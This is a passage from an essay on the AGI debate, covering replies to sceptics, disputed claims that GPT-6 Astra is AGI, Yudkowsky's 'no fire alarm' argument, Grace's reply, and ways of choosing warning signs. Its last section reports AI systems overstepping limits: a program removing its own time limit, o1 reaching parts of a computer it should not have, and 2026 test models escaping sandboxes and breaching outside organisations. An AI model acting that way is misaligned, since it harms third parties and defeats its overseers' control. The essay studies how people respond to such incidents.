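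Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and published a longer version online. They say that Chen and colleagues moved the goalposts, not the sceptics. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a broad range of environments. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that this understanding of general intelligence stayed fairly stable until some people began to equate AGI with broad success on benchmarks, often as commercial incentives grew.

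In some medical studies, models answered accurately even when key information was missing, but their answers became unstable after minor changes to the test conditions. This suggests that the models were partly relying on clues in the test. In another study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models answered confidently.

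This part of the reply passes the test for a fair objection, because both findings concern failures that anyone can look for, and the demand for reliable performance in unfamiliar settings is much older than the models. Its weakness is that newer models may no longer have the same faults, so someone has to keep checking. One such check went against the sceptics in September, when Astra nearly solved the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with the help of its developer's memory features.

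The economic evidence is less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. But this is a forecast, and productivity depends on how fast firms reorganise as well as on what machines can do. Two other studies they cite, on which workplace tasks AI can perform, date from 2023, before all the achievements listed above.

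*Statistical approximation ≠ general intelligence* makes a further claim about mechanism in its title. The paper gives the example of pigeons that learned in 1964 to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly. The example is a good warning against reading too much into one skill, but we know about the pigeons' limits because pigeons fail at other things. A language model that did everything people can do, in unfamiliar settings and just as reliably, would still be a statistical approximation, so we can't predict from that label alone that a model will fail.

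The two sides may also be answering different questions. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical critique published within days of the commentary, notes that Chen and colleagues shift from discussing "general intelligence" to discussing "AGI". A system could have some degree of general intelligence, as a child does, and still fall far short of doing most people's jobs. Turing's 1950 paper, the commentary's starting point, did not use the term AGI.

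### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

A louder dispute followed over whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on 3 September that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

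Both men had an interest in the answer. The Next Web (2026) notes that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and that Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the data centre. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reported that Huang had said in March that AGI "has already been achieved". According to TechSpot, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. If AGI already existed in March, Astra can't have brought it about in September.

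AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and Marcus complained of "no evidence and no definitions". The fair-revision test also applies to claims that AGI has arrived. If someone announces AGI without having said what would count, nobody can check the claim. Investors seem to have taken little notice. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) set out to explain why.

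Astra's admirers could have made a better case for it. It is a single general-purpose system that solved nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems and learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need. It can also use ordinary software. Axios describes a demonstration in which it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while handling other tasks, such as booking a tennis court. Someone listing milestones in 1960, or even in 2015, would have struggled to explain how a machine could do all this without general intelligence.

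AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed, and the results were uneven. Astra had a near-perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath problems, while OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and only 41.4% on AutomationBench. AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test, and Astra remains untested on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence. AGI Society's survey includes the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's house, and the Nilsson Employment Test, which concerns paid jobs.

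AGI Society also warns against adding up the abilities of separate systems. In the same week, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The achievement is therefore weaker evidence of Astra's abilities than of OpenAI's.

The critics' objections can be scored in the same way as the older ones:

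| Objection | Stated beforehand? | Predicts a checkable failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Astra falls short of OpenAI's own definition (Rebecca Johnson, University of Sydney) | The definition was | Yes, at many kinds of paid work |
| AI can't yet do eight of ten listed tasks (Marcus) | Yes, in 2024 | Yes |
| Astra will fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do (Toby Walsh, University of New South Wales) | No, days after the launch | Yes |
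| Statistical approximation is not intelligence | Yes | No |

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is a problem for Brockman's view, because a model that completes 41.4% of an automation test does not clearly meet it. The definition has also mattered legally. Under an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025, an expert panel must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, though a personal belief like Brockman's probably doesn't count as a declaration.

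Walsh told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial failures of this kind. He is probably right that someone will. But one trivial failure proves little, since people have blind spots too, and he made the prediction without saying how many failures would matter.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts himself. It says that Marcus had helped to develop *A Definition of AGI* but answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. This is partly unfair, because he and Brundage published the bet in 2024 and the definition came out in 2025, so he didn't invent a harder test after seeing Astra. But anyone with two published standards can choose the harder one when a new system appears, and Marcus would have a better answer to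 Forrester if he scored Astra on both.

### Yudkowsky's argument that no alarm will sound

These disputes are roughly what Yudkowsky had predicted. In 2017 he argued that there is "no fire alarm" for AGI, meaning no event before AGI itself that will make everybody agree it is near. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. In his summary, 75% of students responded to the smoke when alone, but only 10% did when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care, because people stay put when those around them look calm.

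Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works by creating common knowledge that there may be a fire. Everyone knows this, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. People can therefore leave without fear of looking foolish. Smoke under the door may be better evidence of fire, but people can always argue about what it means.

He gave several reasons to expect only smoke in the case of AGI:

1. Even inventors often fail to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later.
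2. An outsider knows less than the leading project, so an outsider's ignorance of how to build AGI says little about when it will arrive.
3. After any success, a critic can say that the task turned out to be easier than people had thought. That was correct for chess.
4. Only the history of many civilisations like ours could show that a win at Go, say, reliably comes ten years before AGI.

Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of well-known researchers for the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them replied, one naming a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them and the other a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas. The schema forecast seems to have been only narrowly right, since language models passed 80% in mid-2019. Yudkowsky's point was that the other panelists had been confident in their forecasts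 about the coming decades but had little to say about the next two years.

The history is the weakest part of Yudkowsky's argument. Wright is memorable because he was so wrong, and Yudkowsky didn't count the experts who said "decades" and were right. But his point about interpretation doesn't depend on such cases, and it has held up well. He predicted that people would still disagree in the last years or months before AGI, and in 2026 they disagree about whether it is already here.

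### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who ran the surveys of AI researchers, doubts that people need an alarm of this kind. Grace (2021) points out that people often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people who were with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In a shop fire in 1979, ten people died in the restaurant, perhaps because some did not want to leave before paying. She thinks alarms help mainly in other ways, such as waking sleeping people, giving a nervous person something objective to point to, or backing up an authority that tells everyone to get out.

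Grace also argues that people have acted on many risks without any single decisive event. A few scientists worried about experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources), others disagreed, and concern grew until researchers met at the Asilomar conference to discuss the risks. The response to ozone damage was similar. Some researchers investigated it early, a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported them, and several countries banned the chemicals responsible. Grace agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow, but she expects it to delay concern about AI, not prevent it.

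A defender of Yudkowsky can accept all this and still worry. If most risks lack an alarm, that may be one reason people handle them badly, and concern that grows gradually is little use if the danger arrives first. Grace herself says the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

Her most useful suggestion is to build alarms. A smoke detector works because somebody chose a threshold in advance and others agreed what to do when it was crossed. A company can do the same by writing down, while everyone is calm, which test result will make it stop. This also limits the AI effect. After a model reaches the threshold, a manager can still argue that the test was too easy, but carrying on would mean openly breaking a rule.

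### Finding signs in advance, and the time they leave

Cremer and Whittlestone think surveys of expected dates are little help in choosing warning signs, because the surveys don't show why experts disagree or what would change their minds. Their method is to ask experts about what they know first-hand. Machine-learning researchers describe the limits of the techniques they use, and psychologists describe human abilities that machines seem to lack. Overcoming each limit becomes a milestone in a graph of which advances depend on which. The warning signs, which they call canaries, are the milestones that underpin many others and any bottleneck on the way to an important advance.

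Cremer and Whittlestone drew an illustrative graph from interviews with 25 experts. One candidate canary was the ability to form separate, reusable representations of things, which they thought would support grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. Another was flexible memory, which they expected would let a system keep learning from new data and correct what it had already learned.

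The method is hard to apply to the graph because people can't directly observe some of the milestones in it. Language models have become good at grammar and mathematics, but it is hard to say when, or whether, they acquired the kind of representation that was supposed to come first. A milestone inside a system may give better warning than a public one such as a win at chess, but people could miss it altogether.

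Cremer and Whittlestone also assume that some time will pass between a canary and whatever follows it, and they admit that in some cases the next advances could come very quickly. The useful warning is

useful time = time from sign to AGI − time to agree on what it means − time to act

Suppose a sign comes 24 months before AGI. If people argue about it for 12 months and then need 18 months to put safeguards in place, they finish six months after AGI arrives, even though the sign was valid. An earlier sign would leave more time, but it would usually be weaker evidence, because more could happen between it and AGI. Agreeing on a threshold in advance shortens the argument.

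*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from around the start of 2025, allows a rough estimate of how much time would remain before AGI once its indicators were met. It defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. If AGI were only a few years away, its author expected major progress on many indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. The indicators included superhuman scores on very hard benchmarks such as FrontierMath, agents that work for hours on tasks without clear right answers, and at least one fundamentally new technique a year. Even then, the author could hardly imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs. On this view, someone who saw every indicator at the end of 2026 would have about two years left.

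The mathematics indicator has clearly come true. Work without clear right answers is harder to judge, for the same reason that it is hard to train a model to do it. The indicator the author considered most important, how much AI is speeding up AI research, may be visible only inside the leading companies. The people best able to see it would then also have the strongest commercial reasons to keep going.

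### The pauses of 2026

Alexander's 2024 essay also applied the AI effect to warning signs. A research program from the Japanese company Sakana had edited its own code to remove a time limit, and OpenAI's model o1 had got round a fault in a security test by using a part of the computer it was not supposed to reach. He wrote that people in 2010 would have called such behaviour a clear sign of danger, but that in 2024 it seemed boring because each case had a dull explanation. He described a future in which everyone knows that AIs sometimes try to escape from their computers and leaves the matter to the cybersecurity staff. "Nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it," he wrote. He presented this as a possibility he couldn't rule out.

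Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 provided a fair test of the idea. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate them, and had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Someone who held the pessimistic view would have expected both companies to fix the faults and carry on.

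OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that it stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September, after disclosing further incidents. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, which did not reliably follow instructions about what it was allowed to do.

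Taken literally, the prediction was wrong. Real AI systems did something that people had long called a danger sign, and two leading companies stopped valuable work because of it. OpenAI's second reaction was also broader than its first, whereas we would expect it to be weaker if people were simply getting used to such behaviour.

But part of what Alexander foresaw did happen. The pauses in August were short, and OpenAI launched Astra six days after restarting its largest run. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models in the same week. The incidents, unlike those of 2024, also had outside victims. Perhaps only the damage alarmed people, in which case a harmless escape would still seem boring. The companies also had to consider their reputations and possible lawsuits.

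The incidents failed as a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, because they did not produce general agreement that AGI was near. The companies reportedly paused over security and control, which a machine can threaten well before it can do most human work. Events fit Grace's account better. Axios reports that worries about the pace of AI had grown louder since the July disclosure, and that OpenAI had slowed Astra's release for extra safety tests after finding that the model might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own rules. Those rules were an alarm that people had built in advance, and they worked at least to the extent of delaying the release.

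Alexander gave no date for his prediction, so a few months can't settle it. Reactions to later incidents will be better evidence. If models break out of their test environments again in 2027 and no company pauses anything, his prediction will have come true after a delay.
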